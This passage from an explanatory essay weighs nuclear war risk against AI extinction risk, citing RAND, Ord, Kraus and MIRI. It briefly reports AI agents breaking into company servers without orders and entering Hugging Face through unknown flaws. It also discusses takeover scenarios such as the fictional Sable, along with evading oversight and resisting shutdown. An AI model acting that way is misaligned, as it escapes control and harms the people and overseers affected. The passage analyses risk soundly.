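The size of the overlap depends partly on what governments do. RAND's 2025 study concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. It added that this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways that AI could raise the danger when used in or around nuclear forces, or in attacks on them. The July 2026 incident showed that AI agents can break into a company's servers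 without orders, but a nuclear command system would be much harder to break into.

Later in 2025, RAND researchers argued in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* that leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that human oversight limits the risk further. These are good reasons to doubt that a leader would choose war because of AI. They are less reassuring about false alarms, since the events of 1962 and 1983 suggest that deterrence restrains people poorly when they think an attack has already begun. The promise by Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions addresses that danger only in part, because falsified data could still mislead the officers involved.

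### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Some people argue against ranking the two risks separately, because AI could reduce the nuclear one. They say that as long as rival governments have nuclear weapons, an accident or a reckless leader will eventually cause a war, and that political progress is too slow and too easy to reverse. A superintelligence could propose settlements that no human negotiator would find, and it would belong to no nation. More modest systems might help engineers build missile defences or make food without sunlight. On this view, slowing AI down prolongs the nuclear danger.

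Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 0.1% a century, or about 0.001% a year. Even if a superintelligence would remove that risk completely, delaying it by ten years would add only 0.01%. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk by more than that, which is a thousandth of Ord's 10% estimate.

The argument is stronger if one counts only people now alive. The superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.05% a year, so a ten-year delay would add a 0.5% chance of one. If such a catastrophe killed two billion people on average (an invented figure), the delay would cause about 10 million expected deaths. To offset them, it would have to cut the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.12 percentage points, a third of the superforecasters' estimate of that risk.

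Both calculations rest on an assumption that favors AI, which is that it would make nuclear war impossible. But AI could make war more likely. If it helped one country find another's submarines, it would threaten the second country's second-strike capability and give that country a reason to fire first. And if a superintelligence kept the peace by governing humanity permanently, some people would call that an existential catastrophe.

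Another version of the argument rests on the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. If AIs often destroyed their makers, some of those AIs should have spread through the galaxy, and we might have seen them. Nuclear war would explain the lack of signs better, because it leaves nothing behind to spread. But it would have to prevent nearly every civilisation from ever recovering, and the studies of famine and survival give little support for that. Intelligent life could also be rare.

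### Routes that nobody has modelled

Advocates' main reply to the charge of inconsistency is that warheads have known limits, while a superintelligence could find ways to kill people that nobody has thought of. The Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with "a cavalry regiment from 1825" fighting a modern army. Officers in 1825 could not have listed the weapons that would defeat them, so a short list would not have meant they were safe.

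A list of known routes can leave out the worst one for a long time, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. Scientists did not work out the idea of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost four decades after Hiroshima, yet famine now looks like the deadliest effect of a large nuclear war. Advocates should therefore also leave some room for nuclear effects that nobody has modelled, as Grilo's critics argued. It is reasonable to leave more room for AI, because a superintelligence, unlike a warhead, could search for new routes, though how much more is a matter of judgement.

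An estimate of extinction risk from AI can depend mostly on how likely unknown routes to extinction are judged to be. Suppose a superintelligence is trying to kill everyone and has a 2% chance of succeeding by a route like those RAND examined. If it also has an independent 30% chance of succeeding by some unknown route, the combined chance is 31%. If the chance for unknown routes is 1% instead, the combined chance is 3%. Two people who agree about RAND's scenarios could therefore differ by a factor of ten on the overall risk.

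Kraus gives several reasons for a lower figure. Intelligence is not the same as power, and an AI may need slow experiments before it can invent new weapons. Companies and laboratories could improve their security, and simpler AI systems could watch for signs of malice. Billions of other capable agents might exist by then, and some could help stop a hostile AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Their book tells a detailed story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, but Kraus points out that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague it starts.

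The appeal to unknown routes is a reason for concern when it leads to predictions that people can check before a disaster. If more capable systems find routes that humans miss, they should do so first in areas such as computer security and biology. The agents that used previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face are some evidence of this, though only in computer security. Researchers can also test for the abilities that Axios says AI would have to improve before it could cause a doomsday, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. If AI systems stopped improving at these, or if experiments did not get faster, advocates should lower their risk estimates. Advocates can also set limits, as RAND did, by asking how much material, energy and time a route would need.

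The claim becomes untestable when advocates treat every failure to describe a route to extinction as a sign that the AI would be too clever for us to foresee its method. The same reasoning would show that a superintelligence could find an unimagined way to protect everyone.

Ignorance about the routes also can't justify near certainty that one exists. We expect to lose to a strong chess program because people have lost many games to such programs, but there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from MIRI, makes a more cautious claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It warns that the default course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to human extinction, and a 5% chance would be high enough to fit that description.
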